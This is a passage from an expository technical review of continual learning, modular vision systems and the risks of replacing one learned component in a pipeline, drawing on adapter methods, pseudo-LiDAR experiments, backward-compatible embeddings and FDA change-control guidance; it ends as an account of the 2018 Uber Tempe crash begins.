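Here *h* is a vector of activations, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_down might reduce 768 numbers to 16, and W_up would expand them back to 768. Together, the two matrices have about 25,000 weights per layer, compared with about 86 million in the whole frozen network. Researchers mostly test these methods on class-incremental learning, in which each task adds new classes and the system must eventually choose among all the classes without knowing which task an image came from.

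Lou, Fu and Yu (2026), in *Scaling Continual Learning to 300+ Tasks with Bi-Level Routing Mixture-of-Experts*, built one of the most elaborate systems of this kind, called CaRE. Unlike the experts discussed earlier that specialise on their own, CaRE's experts each start with an assigned task. For every task, CaRE adds an adapter, a router and a small classifier to each layer, then freezes them. When an image arrives, each task's classifier assigns probabilities to its own classes, and CaRE calculates their entropy:

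entropy = −(sum over classes of *p* × log *p*)

CaRE uses the routers of the two tasks whose classifiers have the lowest entropy, on the assumption that a confident classifier has been trained on the image's class. Probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, for example, have an entropy of 0.39, while 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 have an entropy of 1.09. Each router selects and weights three adapters. Another adapter, which changes only slightly with each task, is always active.

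Low entropy is an imperfect guide, because an animal classifier shown a picture of a bus must still divide its probabilities among animals, and may do so confidently. It still worked better than the alternatives Lou and colleagues tried. After 100 tasks of ten classes each, CaRE classified 68.3 per cent of test images correctly. Choosing routers by the reconstruction errors of autoencoders, much as *Expert Gate* does, gave 64.4 per cent. Using one router that grew with every task, and removing the small classifiers, gave 44.0 per cent.

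A system can get worse at a task even when the part trained for that task hasn't changed. The adapter for cyclists may be unchanged, for example, yet the system recognises fewer cyclists because a router sends some of their images to other adapters. Suppose the right adapter classifies 90 per cent of its images correctly, and the wrong ones always fail. If the router chooses correctly four times out of five, the system's accuracy is only 72 per cent. Each added task also adds another adapter that the router could choose by mistake.

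### One adapter or many

The next table summarises who or what selects a part in each method, along with a simpler alternative that needs no selection.

| Method | What stays frozen | What grows with each task | How the system selects a part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive networks | All earlier columns | A column and its lateral connections | The user names the task |
| PackNet | Weights kept by earlier tasks | A mask and an output layer, while free weights shrink | The user picks a mask |
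| CaRE | The original network and earlier tasks' parts | An adapter, router and classifier in each layer | Entropy, then routers |
| One shared adapter | The original network | Only the final classifier and its stored statistics | No selection needed |

*One Adapter, One Pass* (Dopico-Castro, Fontenla-Romero et al., 2026) tests whether a single adapter that keeps learning can match methods that add more adapters. It compares this approach with TUNA and EASE, which add an adapter for each task, and SEMA, which adds adapters when it detects a change in the data. The table gives each method's final accuracy on three sets of images and the energy it used to classify 1,000 images from ImageNet-R, a collection that includes paintings, toys and cartoons.

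| Method | ImageNet-R, 10 tasks | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | VTAB, 5 tasks | Energy (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adapter, always learning | 80.4% | 91.0% | 94.2% | 456 |
| One adapter, frozen after the first task | 79.3% | 90.2% | 93.7% | – |
| TUNA | 78.9% | 90.6% | 92.4% | 5,252 |
| EASE | 75.4% | 85.0% | 92.3% | 4,754 |
| SEMA | 73.1% | 82.8% | 87.5% | 479 |

EASE and TUNA use so much energy because they process each image once for every task, and TUNA adds one more pass. With 300 tasks, each would need about 300 passes per image. The accuracy figures compare whole systems, each trained with its own recipe, so they do not isolate the effect of having more adapters. But an adapter that stops learning after the first task comes close to the best result on all three collections, which suggests that the frozen network provides most of the protection for old abilities.

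Lou and colleagues found something similar on their much longer sequences. After 100 tasks, APER, which also relies on one shared adapter, reached 62.2 per cent, ahead of TUNA at 60.0, EASE at 53.5 and SEMA at 34.0 but well behind CaRE. Dopico-Castro and colleagues did not test CaRE. Lou and colleagues report that it reached 80.5, 92.0 and 93.8 per cent on the three collections in the table, so CaRE and the adapter that keeps learning look about equally good over 5 to 20 tasks. These figures come from different experiments, however, and the order in which classes arrive can change the results. CaRE's advantage over simpler methods is clearer over hundreds of tasks, but nobody has yet compared it with the adapter that keeps learning on sequences that long.

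The single adapter did not prevent forgetting on its own. The final classifier in this design stores statistics about the vectors that each class produces. When the adapter learns a new task, old classes produce different vectors, and the stored statistics no longer describe them. Dopico-Castro and colleagues call this classifier obsolescence. They measured it by retraining only the classifier on data from all the tasks, which a real continual learner would not have. On ImageNet-R this recovered 2.2 percentage points, so the adapter had kept information about the old classes that the outdated classifier could not use.

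To correct the statistics without old data, they passed the new task's images through the adapter before and after training it. They found the linear map that best converts the old vectors into the new ones and applied it to the stored statistics. On its own, this halved the loss on ImageNet-R but made things worse on CIFAR-100, where the vectors had moved too far over 20 tasks. Adding a penalty for moving them during training fixed that. The adapter is a module upstream of the classifier, and the method keeps the interface between the two consistent.

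Separate adapters did protect old classes when the tasks were clearly different. VTAB has five visually distinct domains with ten classes each. Normally each task contains one domain, but Dopico-Castro and colleagues also spread the domains across tasks, so that each task contained a mixture. EASE lost 8.6 points of accuracy when the domains were mixed. A system with one adapter per domain lost 13.4 points, even though it was given each image's correct domain, while the single adapter lost only 0.6. Since perfect routing didn't prevent the loss, the cause was splitting the domains over time. Each domain's adapter had to be trained in several stages, and its classifier became out of date like any other. Correcting the stored statistics restored the accuracy.

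Engineers can also separate tasks during training and combine them later. *One Adapter for All* (2026) trains a new set of adapters for each task while keeping earlier ones frozen, then merges them into one for use. This avoids routing and repeated passes, but the merged adapter no longer keeps the tasks separate.

### When separation helps

*Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) tested whether networks that had evolved to be modular would forget less. Each simulated animal met four foods in summer and four different ones in winter, and had to learn which were poisonous. The seasons alternated for three years, so an animal that remembered last summer's foods had an advantage. Some populations evolved with a penalty on connections, which had produced modules in the earlier retina experiments.

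The median score was 0.94 with the cost and 0.78 without it, where 1 is perfect and an animal that eats everything scores 0.5. Ellefsen and colleagues then repeated the experiment but erased the animals' memories at the end of every season. Both groups now scored 0.91. The cost had therefore helped by improving memory across seasons rather than by speeding up learning within one. In the networks without the cost, memories from earlier seasons had lowered the score.

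It is less certain that modules caused the improvement. The connection cost raised modularity only from 0.20 to 0.25, but it cut the median number of connections from 82 to about 36. Ellefsen and colleagues could not rule out that having fewer connections reduced forgetting directly. The networks also needed neuromodulation, signals that turn learning up or down at particular connections. Without it, both groups learned poorly, scoring 0.72 and 0.70. The summer and winter foods had separate input neurons from the start, whereas two objects in a photograph activate many of the same early detectors.

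*When Does Structure Matter in Continual Learning?* (Korte, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) and *Dimensionality Controls When Modularity Helps in Continual Learning* (Korte, Adriano and colleagues, 2026) examine when separation matters. They come from largely the same group and use the same experiment, so the second is not an independent replication. A network first learned where six plants belonged on a circular dial in summer and in winter. The same angle separated every plant's two positions, and this angle was the task's rule. The network then learned six new plants whose rule was the same, slightly different or very different, before returning to the original plants. One version of the network had 50 recurrent units, while the other had two separate groups of 25, one for each set of plants, with a shared output layer.

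The researchers also multiplied the starting weights by a factor between 0.001 and 2. Large starting weights led to high-dimensional activity, which varied in many independent directions, while small ones led to activity that varied in only a few. With large starting weights, the single and modular networks performed about equally well. With the smallest ones, the single network lost much of its accuracy on the original plants after learning a very different rule, but the modular network did not.

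Korte and colleagues suggest that tasks have to compete for directions when there are few of them. The gradient formula shows why this could cause forgetting. In an output layer, the gradient for each weight is an output error multiplied by an activation, so the dot product for two examples is

(dot product of their errors) × (dot product of their activations)

If the activations for A and B are at right angles, training the output layer on B does not affect A, even though the tasks share its weights. Two random directions tend to be closer to a right angle in higher dimensions. The typical size of the dot product between two random unit vectors is about 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.14 in fifty. Korte and colleagues describe the tasks' subspaces in the high-dimensional networks as still relatively entangled, which fits this explanation less well. The size of the starting weights also affects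 training, so dimensionality may not be the only cause.

The modular structure that protected old learning also allowed little transfer, even when the new rule was identical to the old one. The experimenters also sent each set of plants to the right group, so the network did not have to do the routing itself. Korte and colleagues leave open whether their result extends to larger networks and longer sequences. If it does, it might help explain why a single adapter works so well with the high-dimensional activity of large vision networks, but none of these experiments tested that.

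Bazhenov, Grubas and Putkaradze (2026), in *The Neural Division of Labor*, report a much larger benefit from separation. They worked with spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, and gave each of the ten handwritten digits its own group of neurons, unconnected to the others. The networks learned the first few digits and then the rest. During the second stage, the only training images for the old digits were noisy copies of each digit's average image. Accuracy on the first digits fell to between 20 and 30 per cent in an ordinary dense network, but stayed between 80 and 90 per cent in the network with separate groups.

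However, Bazhenov and colleagues had frozen the groups for the old digits, while every weight in the dense network could still change. When they left the groups unfrozen in one test, accuracy on the old digits fell to about 40 per cent, so freezing accounts for much of the difference. They reply that separation made it obvious which weights to freeze, which is a real advantage. But PackNet can reserve and freeze weights inside a dense network too, and the researchers did not compare their system with it.

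### Why perception is a hard place to make changes

In a robot or a car, many later parts depend on the same visual encoder, the network that turns camera images into vectors. A world model, which predicts what will happen after an action, shows how this makes changes spread:

current state = encoder(previous state, previous action, camera images)

predicted next state = dynamics(current state, action)

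When a robot learns a new action in a familiar scene, the dynamics network has to learn from unfamiliar actions, but the state vectors it receives stay much the same. Training on objects that look different changes the encoder, which may then produce different state vectors for old scenes too. This affects the dynamics network and everything else that uses those vectors. Classifier obsolescence is a small case of the same problem.

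*Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (Zhou, Watson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with a simulated robot arm. In the action sequences, the scene stayed the same while the arm learned different movements, such as reaching within different planes. In the perception sequences, the arm made roughly the same movements with objects of different colours, such as moving a cube between differently coloured bins. The combined sequences changed both and ended with tasks such as opening a drawer and putting a cube inside.

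The forgetting score measures how much performance on earlier tasks drops after later training, on a scale where 0 is failure and 100 matches a scripted expert. The table averages results across ordinary training and three methods meant to reduce forgetting, including Kirkpatrick's penalty and PackNet. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 are two widely used world models.

| What changes between tasks | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 |
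|---|---|---|
| Actions | 5.94 | 32.15 |
| Appearance | 11.79 | 57.81 |
| Both | 30.12 | 68.68 |

Changes in appearance caused nearly twice as much forgetting as changes in action in both models. The encoder may not explain the whole gap, because the sequences also differ in difficulty. Reaching towards a point is simpler than moving a cube between bins. DreamerV3 probably forgets less because it learns to reconstruct the camera images. Zhou and colleagues think this makes its states retain details of the scene that the current task doesn't need.

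The benchmark also tested a modular world model, PWM, which adds three dynamics experts for each task and freezes the old ones. When its encoder kept learning, PWM did no better than TD-MPC2. Zhou and colleagues then gave both models the same frozen encoder, pretrained on demonstrations of every task. PWM's forgetting score was 3.85, compared with 34.97 for TD-MPC2, and it learned the final tasks about as quickly. This suggests that separate experts can protect old abilities if their inputs stay stable, although PWM also had extra capacity. A real robot could not use such an encoder, because training it would require demonstrations of tasks the robot had not yet encountered.

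PackNet almost eliminated forgetting without such an encoder, because it reserves weights in both the encoder and the dynamics network. But it learned the final tasks more slowly than ordinary training, because each task left fewer free weights. Replay, which mixes in 5 per cent of the data from earlier tasks, learned the final tasks fastest and roughly halved the forgetting. Kirkpatrick's penalty slowed learning so much that training new models from scratch would have worked better.

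Adapter methods freeze a large vision network to keep their inputs stable. This works well if the network already extracts the features a new task needs. In Dopico-Castro and colleagues' tests on the photographs of CIFAR-100, the frozen network reached 86.2 per cent accuracy without an adapter and 91.0 per cent with the adapter that kept learning. On ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and cartoons, it reached 65.3 per cent without an adapter and 80.4 per cent with that one. So engineers lose more accuracy by leaving the network's visual processing unchanged when the new images are less like those it was first trained on.

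## Replacing one part of a working system

Replacing one part of a perception system can cause trouble if other parts have adapted to its errors. Suppose a car's depth estimator places every object 2 metres too far away, and the braking model has learned to subtract 2 metres. If engineers correct only the estimator, the braking model still subtracts 2 metres, and the car brakes for an obstacle at 20 metres as if it were at 18.

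Retraining the braking model on the corrected distances solves the problem. This is the sort of compensating change Marr expected when parts depend on each other. But the engineers will only retrain the model if they know that it relies on the estimator's error, and such dependence is often hard to detect in a large system.

### Changing anything changes everything

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) describe the same failure from their experience at Google. A model that uses a miscalibrated signal has probably adapted to the miscalibration, so correcting the signal without warning can cause sudden problems. They call dependence between learned parts entanglement, and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

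Entanglement means that changing one part of a system can affect how the system should use parts that have not changed. Suppose a downstream model combines two depth estimates whose errors are unrelated. The stereo estimate is typically off by 1 metre and the single-camera estimate by 2 metres, so the best combination gives them weights of 80 and 20 per cent. If engineers improve the single-camera estimate until it is also off by about 1 metre, the best weights become 50 and 50, and the system should rely much less on the stereo estimate even though that estimate is the same as before.

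Teams also create dependence by taking shortcuts. A team that needs distances for a slightly different camera may train a small model to correct the existing estimates, and another team may then correct the corrected ones. Sculley and colleagues warn that such correction cascades can lead to a deadlock, in which improving any one component makes the whole system worse. Other teams may read a model's output from a log file without telling its owners, who then can't tell which teams a change will affect. Sculley and colleagues' suggested remedies include restricting access to outputs and keeping a frozen copy of each output until someone has checked the new version. Frozen copies go out of date, though, and maintaining several versions of an output takes more work than maintaining one.

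Taken literally, the slogan is compatible with near decomposability, since even weakly linked parts affect each other a little. Sculley and colleagues were reporting from experience, and they give no figures for how strong the links usually are.

### When retraining does not help

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, studied a harder case, in which the damage remains after retraining. They define a self-defeating improvement as an update that makes an upstream model better by its own measure and at least one downstream model worse, even after engineers have retrained all the downstream models with the same learning algorithm. Let *v* and *v*′ be the old and new upstream models, *w* the original downstream model, *w*′ its retrained version, and ℓ the error on a fixed test set. Then

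ℓ(v′) ≤ ℓ(v), but ℓ(w′) > ℓ(w)

The definition applies when engineers train the models separately. Joint training could resolve some of these cases, but it may be impractical if a cloud provider owns one of the models, or if hundreds of downstream models with conflicting requirements share one upstream model.

To locate the damage, Wu and colleagues compare four error rates:

- E is the error of the downstream model that the engineers actually trained.
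- E_type is the lowest error that any model of the same type could reach with this upstream model.
- E_any is the lowest error that a downstream model of any type could reach with this upstream model.
- E_best is the lowest error possible with any upstream and downstream models.

The avoidable error then splits into three terms:

E − E_best = (E_any − E_best) + (E_type − E_any) + (E − E_type)

The three terms are, in order, the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. If the four error rates were 12, 9, 7 and 5 per cent, the terms would be 2, 2 and 3 points. When an update makes the downstream model worse, at least one of the terms must have grown.

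The upstream error grows when the new output contains less of the information that the downstream task needs. For example, an image network might get better at telling cats from dogs by giving all dogs nearly the same vector. No amount of training would then let a downstream model identify a dog's breed from that vector.

The approximation error grows when the downstream model is too simple to use the better input. Suppose objects at positions 1 and 3 are hazards and an object at position 2 is safe. The old upstream model mistakenly puts both hazards at 1, so a downstream model that can draw only one dividing line draws it at 1.5 and classifies all three objects correctly. The new upstream model gets all three positions right, so no single line separates the hazards from the safe object. A downstream model that could draw two lines could still classify all three correctly.

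The estimation error grows when a good downstream model of the right type exists but training doesn't find it, usually because there is too little data. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier trained on only six examples. Better upstream predictions make the ideal boundary more complicated, and six examples are no longer enough to find it.

### Two upstream models whose errors cancel

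A downstream model may also depend on two upstream models whose errors happen to cancel. Suppose one model estimates the distance from the car to the kerb, and another the distance from the kerb to a pedestrian standing beyond it. The braking model adds the two estimates. The true distances are 15 and 5 metres, but both models put the kerb in the same wrong place, which varies from frame to frame.

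| Frame | Car to kerb | Kerb to pedestrian | Total | Total after correcting the first model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 m | 4 m | 20 m | 15 + 4 = 19 m |
| 2 | 14 m | 6 m | 20 m | 15 + 6 = 21 m |

Retraining corrected the constant 2-metre error in the earlier example, but it can't correct this one. When the second model gives 4 metres, the braking model can't distinguish a misplaced kerb from a pedestrian who really is 4 metres beyond the kerb. The first model's old error contained the information needed to cancel the second model's error.

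Wu and colleagues split the upstream error again to cover such cases:

upstream error = (lowest error with *u* and *v* − lowest error with *u* and its best partner) + (lowest error with *u* and its best partner − E_best)

Here *u* and *v* are the two upstream models, and the first bracket is the upstream compatibility error. This error is zero in the original kerb system, where each model is the best one to pair with the other. After the correction, the best model to pair with the first would also put the kerb in the right place.

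An update can also make a system worse by making two models' errors too similar. If two depth estimators have unrelated errors of typically 1 metre, averaging their estimates reduces the typical error to 0.71 metres. Suppose engineers then improve one estimator to 0.9 metres, but its errors now have a correlation of 0.9 with the other's. The average is now typically off by 0.93 metres. Retraining the weights can reduce this to 0.9 metres at best, by ignoring the weaker estimator, and that is still worse than the original 0.71. Sculley and colleagues warned of this danger in systems that combine several models.

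These examples may look contrived, and Wu and colleagues concede this about their own, but they argue that such correlations can arise when the training targets are related. In online advertising, for instance, people must click on an advertisement before they can buy a product through it, so a model that predicts clicks and one that predicts purchases may well make related errors.

### Better disparity, worse detection

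Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a version of the pseudo-LiDAR pipeline, in which one network estimates disparity from a pair of camera images and separate detectors look for cars and pedestrians in the resulting point cloud. The images came from KITTI, a standard collection of driving scenes. The original disparity network was trained to minimise depth error, and the new one to minimise disparity error, which was also the measure they used to compare the two. The new network's average disparity error was 1.21, down from 1.28.

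Two detector designs, PointRCNN and Frustum PointNet, were each trained separately on the output of each disparity network. The table gives average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that is higher when a detector finds more of the real objects and raises fewer false alarms. The last column shows the results when the detectors received the true disparities.

| Detector | Original disparity network | New disparity network | True disparities |
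|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, PointRCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, PointRCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Three of the four scores fell. The fourth barely changed in three dimensions, but it fell from 50.49 to 48.29 when Wu and colleagues compared the boxes as seen from above. The drop of nearly seven points for pedestrians is more convincing than the losses on cars, which are only about one point and have no error bars.

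For cars, the likely cause is a mismatch between what the new network had learned and what the detector needed. Depth equals a constant divided by disparity. If the constant is 400, an object 10 metres away has a disparity of 40, and a disparity error of 1 shifts it by about a quarter of a metre. At 50 metres the disparity is only 8, and the same error shifts the object by about 7 metres. Training on depth error therefore gives much more weight to distant objects, while training on disparity error weights both errors equally. The new network did better within 20 metres, where its disparity error fell from 1.32 to 1.21, but beyond 40 metres the error rose from 1.12 to 1.20. Most cars in the images are fairly far away, so the upstream error in the decomposition went up.

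That explanation doesn't work for pedestrians, because the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the new network was more accurate. Wu and colleagues suspected the training data, which included people at all distances. The new network's points for distant people were noisier, which may have made it harder for the detectors to learn what a pedestrian looks like. To check, they retrained the detectors without the people beyond 20 metres.

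| Pedestrian detector, trained on nearby people only | Original disparity network | New disparity network |
|---|---|---|
| PointRCNN | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Frustum PointNet | 44.10 | 46.14 |

With this change, the better disparity network improved detection, so the problem had been in the downstream terms. For PointRCNN, the repair achieved less than the full gap between the columns. Its new score of 34.20 is about the same as the 34.42 it had before any update, and part of the gap exists because the original combination got worse with less training data. Frustum PointNet did gain about three points overall. Wu and colleagues did not run a similar check for cars, so the explanation for cars rests only on where the errors and the cars were.

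True disparities, which are right at every distance, raised PointRCNN's score for cars to 68.06. The new network reduced average disparity error but made detection worse, because it gained accuracy at short range and lost it at long range. Better depth estimation could still improve this detector's score by as much as 28 points, but a lower average error can be a poor guide to whether an update will help.

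The result also depends on the choice of measure. If Wu and colleagues had compared the networks by depth error, the original would probably have scored better, and the update would not have counted as an improvement. A team with a single downstream model can try to choose a measure that suits that model. This is harder when one upstream model feeds both a detector for distant cars and a detector for nearby pedestrians.

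### How common is the problem?

Nobody seems to have replicated the stereo experiment directly. The nearest later evidence comes from systems built around language models. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) describes a program that automatically improved a coding agent's memory, tools, instructions and supporting software. Three of the new parts raised the agent's score when added alone, by amounts that sum to 11.1 percentage points, but all four together raised it by only 7.3. The fourth part, the new instructions, lowered the score by 2.3 points when used alone, because following them required the other new parts. The parts were strongly entangled, but this isn't a self-defeating improvement in the strict sense, because no separate test showed that the instructions had improved.

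Putting a better model in one module can make another module worse, as happens in the pseudo-LiDAR pipeline. The analysis in *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* (2025) relies on the assumption that this never happens, which may well hold in many other systems.

Replacing parts individually can make a system faster to improve. *Scalable Inference Architectures for Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes a year of running multi-model systems for businesses. Engineers could change one model, such as the one that retrieves documents, keep the others fixed and measure the effect. This cut the average time to improve a model from two or three weeks to two or three days. They also found that they needed to measure the whole system, because a model could meet its own limit on response time and still make the system too slow.

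Wu and colleagues left open whether making an upstream model fairer could make a downstream one less fair. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) gives a partial answer for models that a second developer fine-tunes. In its mathematical analysis, the fine-tuned model may not inherit a constraint placed on the original, and fine-tuning can reverse the constraint's effect. However, the constraint forces the second developer to give up more performance to reach a different goal.

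### Avoiding new mistakes

Suppose an old classifier gets 900 of 1,000 images right and its replacement gets 920. The replacement may have fixed 20 mistakes and made no new ones, or fixed 70 and made 50. Researchers call the new mistakes negative flips. They matter because later parts of the system, and the people who use it, may rely on the answers that changed.

Engineers can discourage negative flips during training by adding a penalty to the error:

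loss = prediction error + λ × (disagreement with the old model on examples it got right)

A large λ makes the new model safer to install but may also make it less accurate. If fixing 70 of the old model's mistakes requires making 50 new ones, a new model that makes none might fix only 10. If the old model gave 900 correct answers, the new one would then give 910 instead of 920.

Engineers can apply the same idea to depth estimates, which are not simply right or wrong, by comparing errors within groups of cases. In the stereo experiment, a rule that error may not increase in any distance range would have blocked the new disparity network, because its error was higher than the old network's for objects more than 40 metres away. Sculley and colleagues likewise recommend measuring performance on separate slices of the data. Someone has to choose those slices, and a bad choice could hide an increase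 in error.

### Keeping the interface the same

Engineers can also protect downstream models by making the new part's output match the old part's. In the braking example, they could add 2 metres to the corrected distances before passing them on, so that the braking model would work as before without retraining. But the system would keep a known error indefinitely, and the next team to use those distances would have to correct for it again.

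Many perception networks output vectors, which are harder to match. Suppose the old network represents cyclists by vectors near (1, 0) and pedestrians by vectors near (0, 1), and the new network does the opposite. Both separate the two groups equally well, but a classifier trained on the old vectors would confuse them. According to *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025), networks rarely produce matching vectors even when trained in the same way on the same data. After an update, an image search service may therefore have to reprocess its entire collection, which takes a lot of computation.

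Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperspherical Simplex Representations for Backward-Compatible Retrieval*, use a definition of backward compatibility that Shen and colleagues proposed in 2020. For any two images *i* and *j*,

- distance(new *i*, old *j*) ≤ distance(old *i*, old *j*) if they belong to the same class
- distance(new *i*, old *j*) ≥ distance(old *i*, old *j*) if they belong to different classes

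In the example, the old vectors of two cyclists are almost identical, but the distance between one cyclist's new vector and the other's old vector is about 1.4, so the new network fails the first condition.

Shen and colleagues' method freezes the old classifier and trains the new network to produce vectors that work with it. Networks trained for compatibility often perform worse than networks trained without that requirement. For instance, if the old network placed cyclists and motorcyclists close together, a new one might do better by separating them, but that would move at least one group from its old position. One way to avoid this is to keep the old dimensions for compatibility and add new ones for new information, although the vectors then get longer with each update.

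Another option is to train the new network freely and translate its vectors afterwards. A rotation or reflection preserves every distance, so it does not damage what the network has learned, but it only works well if the two sets of vectors have nearly the same shape. A more flexible map can stretch the vectors to fit, at the risk of distorting them. The 2025 paper looks for a compromise. For a map with weights *W*, it measures the departure from a rotation or reflection as

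D = ‖WᵀW − I‖

and applies a penalty that takes full effect only when *D* rises above a chosen limit. In two dimensions, stretching one axis by a tenth gives a *D* of 0.21, while doubling it gives 3. A limit of 1 would mostly permit the first and discourage the second.

The 2026 paper uses the network's scores for each class as the vector, so it needs neither special training nor a learned translation. Training on the same labels pushes these scores towards the same patterns, so scores from different networks already roughly line up. A fixed formula realigns them when an update adds classes. The method is competitive with others for image search. A driving system would probably benefit less, because class scores contain little information about where an object is or which way it is facing.

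### Choosing which tests to rerun

After a replacement, engineers could retest every system that uses the part, but this takes time and money. For ordinary software, tools can trace which tests a code change might affect. Qin, Luan and colleagues tried this approach on retrained robot controllers in *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026). Retraining had changed every weight file but left the source code unchanged, so a tool that compared source code selected no tests, and one that compared weight files selected all of them.

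In their main experiment, Qin and colleagues used a simulated two-armed robot that had to put a peg in a hole. Separate controllers handled reaching, grasping, lifting and placing. The researchers trained four versions of each and examined 48 possible replacements. They first measured how often each controller succeeded when it ran the whole task alone. One reaching controller succeeded 88 per cent of the time, while no other controller exceeded 32 per cent. Swapping that controller into a system raised the system's success rate by 46 to 55 percentage points, and swapping it out lowered the rate by 31 to 59 points. Across all swaps of reaching controllers, these gains and losses cancelled out, so the average effect did not show them.

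The team then compared rules for deciding which replacements to accept. Under the hybrid rule, the decision is based on the solo success rates if they differ by at least 10 points, and otherwise on a test of the whole system. Half of the 48 replacements were harmful by the team's definition.

| Rule | Correct decisions | Harmful replacements accepted, out of 24 | Replacements that needed a full test |
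|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 50.0% | 24 | 0% |
| Solo success rates only | 75.0% | 11 | 0% |
| Hybrid | 81.25% | 9 | 50% |
| Full test every time | 75.0% | 12 | 100% |

Testing everything did no better than the useful rule that used the fewest resources, because the full test allowed a drop of up to 5 points, whereas Qin and colleagues counted any drop, and even a tie, as harmful. Twelve replacements were within the test's limit but counted as harmful. When the team used 30 trials for each measurement instead of 100, full testing made 85.4 per cent of decisions correctly and the hybrid rule 75.0 per cent. The hybrid rule's lead in the table comes from three decisions and could easily be due to chance. The hybrid rule did better than a rule that ran the same number of full tests on randomly chosen replacements, but it let through 9 of the 24 harmful replacements.

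The shortcut would be less reliable for perception. A robot controller's solo success rate measures performance on the final task, but a disparity network cannot drive a car by itself. Engineers have to score it on something else, such as disparity error, and in the stereo experiment the wrong network scored better.

### Recertifying parts after a model change

A part may also need to be checked again when something else changes. Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, studied small programs that direct a vision-language model to zoom in on parts of a screenshot before it decides where to click. A program that helps one model might hinder its replacement. Testing each program again takes two to four requests to the model for every task. Zhang and colleagues tried a method called replay, which takes only one request, in which the new model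 looks at the close-ups the old model chose.

The tests covered five programs and three models from one provider, including two switches to a larger model. On screenshots of professional software, the programs raised accuracy by 10.4 to 17.7 points. On a sample of open-source applications, they either left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 10.4 points.

No program's effect detectably reversed after either model change, so the study could not test the case that matters most, in which a program that used to help starts to do harm, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Keeping the old decisions gave the best possible result in three of four comparisons, but only because the right decisions had stayed the same. Smaller changes could also have gone undetected because the tests on open-source applications could not reliably detect effects below about 4 to 8 points. However, Zhang and colleagues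 cite work by Cheng and colleagues from October 2026 in which the value of such skills did reverse between models.

Replay worked poorly when none of the old model's close-ups contained the target, which happened in 4 to 18 per cent of tasks. In those tasks, the new model succeeded at most 9 per cent of the time with the old close-ups, but 21 to 45 per cent of the time when it chose its own. Full retesting also led to mistakes. In one comparison, it gave 79.3 per cent accuracy on new applications, while switching off every program would have given 83.3 per cent. Two programs had looked neutral or slightly helpful on the applications used for retesting but were harmful on the new ones.

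### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, makers of medical imaging software can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain updates before they build them. They describe these updates in a document called a predetermined change control plan. The current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), replaced a version issued in December 2024. It covers AI-enabled devices under all three of the FDA's main review routes. Its recommendations are not legally binding.

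The three parts of a plan describe the intended changes, set out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks. The examples in the earlier version, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), include software for skin lesions and software that checks the position of a feeding tube on an X-ray. If the maker of the X-ray software expects to retrain it on images from new scanners, the plan could specify which images to collect, how to retrain the network, and what accuracy the new version must reach on a fixed test set. The FDA reviews the plan once, together with the device. The maker can then release each covered update without a new submission if it follows the plan. Jha explains in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* that changes outside the plan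 still need FDA review.

Approving a change in advance works only if the planned tests would detect any harm it causes. If the X-ray software first outlines the tube and then judges whether its position is safe, a change could improve the outlines but make the final judgement worse, and a test of the outlines alone would miss this. The manufacturer would need to test the final judgement too, after retraining the second step. It would also need to know which other products use the outlines.

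The rules may develop further. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to evaluate and monitor devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). AI is also among its priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026).

Doctors who use such software are also downstream of it, because they learn from experience when to trust its answers, much as the braking model learned to subtract 2 metres. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) discusses evidence from Bansal and colleagues that an update can invalidate what users have learned and sharply reduce the accuracy of people and software working together. Two patients with the same symptoms and history might receive different diagnoses if one is seen before an update and the other after it, and the doctor may have no way to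 find out why. Performance recovers as users adjust to the new version, but their mistakes in the meantime could harm patients.

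## Auditing perception through its intermediate outputs

If the feeding-tube software from the previous section displays its outline of the tube along with its verdict, a doctor who disagrees can see whether the software traced the tube wrongly or traced it correctly but misjudged the result. Depth maps, lists of objects and named features can help people locate errors in other perception systems in the same way.

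Before a car goes on the road, engineers can compare the list of objects its perception system outputs with labelled scenes and count what it missed. During a drive, a separate program can reject a planned path that runs through an object on the list. After a crash, the recorded lists show what the system detected and when. An auditor with only the camera footage and the steering commands would know that the car hit someone, but not whether it failed to detect the person or detected them and failed to brake.

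### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself, with an Uber employee in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the system's records from Uber. The agency's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses these records to reconstruct the last ten seconds before the crash.

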